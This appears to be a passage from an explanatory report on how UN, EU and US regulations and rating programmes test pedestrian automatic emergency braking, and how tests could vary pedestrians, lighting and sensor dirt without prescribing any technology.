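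A UN working group began revising the regulation in 2026. The regulation currently requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes for another vehicle. One change under discussion would drop this minimum, so that the warning need only come by the time emergency braking starts, as is already the case for pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers and suppliers agree with this change. A warning that late doesn't give the driver time to act first, so a pedestrian's safety depends almost entirely on the system's own detection.

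### Regulation 171 and the limits a carmaker declares

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 features, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The manufacturer must declare the conditions in which the system works. The system must detect, as far as it can, when it reaches the limits of those conditions, inform the driver and hand back control safely. It must also monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if not.

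This comes closer to requiring self-assessment than anything in Regulation 152, but it works best for limits that a manufacturer can describe in advance. For example, a carmaker can declare that its system doesn't work in dense fog, and testers can check how the car responds. Declaring that the system doesn't recognise people unlike those in its training data wouldn't be useful, because neither the testers nor the car could determine where that limit lies.

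Outsiders also can't easily check how an authority applied the regulation. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. An EU-wide vote was expected that October. The review could show what evidence Tesla supplied that FSD detects glare or fog, an ability NHTSA doubts. In March, the UN's vehicle regulation forum noted progress on a new series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

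### The EU AI Act mostly works through type approval

The EU's AI Act largely exempts products that the EU's vehicle type-approval laws cover, so a carmaker doesn't need separate approval under the Act for a pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes. Such a detector would otherwise seem to fall under the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include risk management, the quality of training data, accuracy and robustness.

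Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those type-approval laws. This avoids two overlapping approvals for one car, and it means that any effect on pedestrian AEB will come through future vehicle rules. The Act's general accuracy requirement won't by itself set a limit on missed pedestrians.

### Ratings for car buyers

NHTSA's rating programme evaluates pedestrian AEB as one of several driver assistance technologies. Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety* reports that this was due to start with model year 2026, but that NHTSA planned to postpone it to 2027 at carmakers' request. Carmakers said they asked because NHTSA had not published a pedestrian crash test procedure in time.

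In September 2026, NHTSA announced that 102 models from ten manufacturers had met its first criteria for pedestrian protection. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models* explains that the tests measure how badly the bonnet, windscreen area and bumper would injure a person hit by the car. Buyers could easily misread the results, because a model could pass all of these tests without ever detecting a pedestrian.

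NHTSA has also proposed a rating for automatic braking in reverse. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* lists four criteria: the car must not touch the mannequin, must sound a warning before it brakes, have the function on by default, and normally hold the brakes after stopping.

Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, has tested AEB with pedestrian dummies for years. For 2026 it reorganised its ratings into four stages, including crash avoidance, and added credit for robustness, meaning performance when testers vary the standard scenarios. This is a sensible way to address cars that pass only the exact test. Its value for unfamiliar pedestrians depends on whether testers vary clothing or posture, which tests recognition, or approach speed, which mainly tests tracking and braking.

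### What the mannequins leave out

FMVSS 127 sets no requirements for confidence scores, and none of the other regulations or rating programmes is known to test calibration. NHTSA asks about a system's thresholds when it investigates a company, as it has with Tesla, but not before a car goes on sale.

The US rule also does not test how cars respond to unfamiliar people. Its adult mannequin walks or stands upright, and its child mannequin only walks. Carmakers know the specifications of both mannequins in advance and can include them in their training data, so the mannequins can match that data more closely than most real pedestrians do. A good result shows that the car can detect those two mannequins and brake in time.

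A pass also doesn't show how close the car came to failing. The car passes even if its system scores the mannequin just above the decision threshold, and in slightly dimmer light that score might fall below it.

### Better tests without prescribing the technology

A limit on calibration error, which would regulate the detector directly, would be easy to meet without improving the system and would mean little for a driving network that produces no pedestrian score. It could also favour a perfectly calibrated ordinary camera over a thermal camera that might find people the ordinary one misses in the dark.

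FMVSS 127 and Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) both define AEB without mentioning cameras, radar or neural networks. A carmaker can choose whatever sensors work, and a regulator can judge the result without access to the company's software. The current tests include too few people and conditions, but regulators could add more without prescribing any technology.

FMVSS 127 lets testers choose "any" speed within a range, so carmakers know the range in advance but have to be ready for every speed in it. NHTSA could vary the pedestrians in its tests the same way, by publishing a long list of clothes, postures and mobility aids from which testers may choose any combination. This would address the strongest objection to more varied tests, which is that carmakers have to know what the law requires before they certify a car.

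Testing even a few randomly chosen outfits would expose common weaknesses. If a car fails for one in five outfits, testers who try ten have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails for one in a thousand, the chance is only 1 percent, so testers would still miss failures involving rare kinds of pedestrian.

Testers could measure the safety margin in a similar way, by dimming the lights a little after each run until the car hits the mannequin. They could also test self-assessment by adding dust to the camera in small steps and recording whether the warning light comes on before the first collision. Both tests would work on any car, whether or not its detector produces a confidence score.
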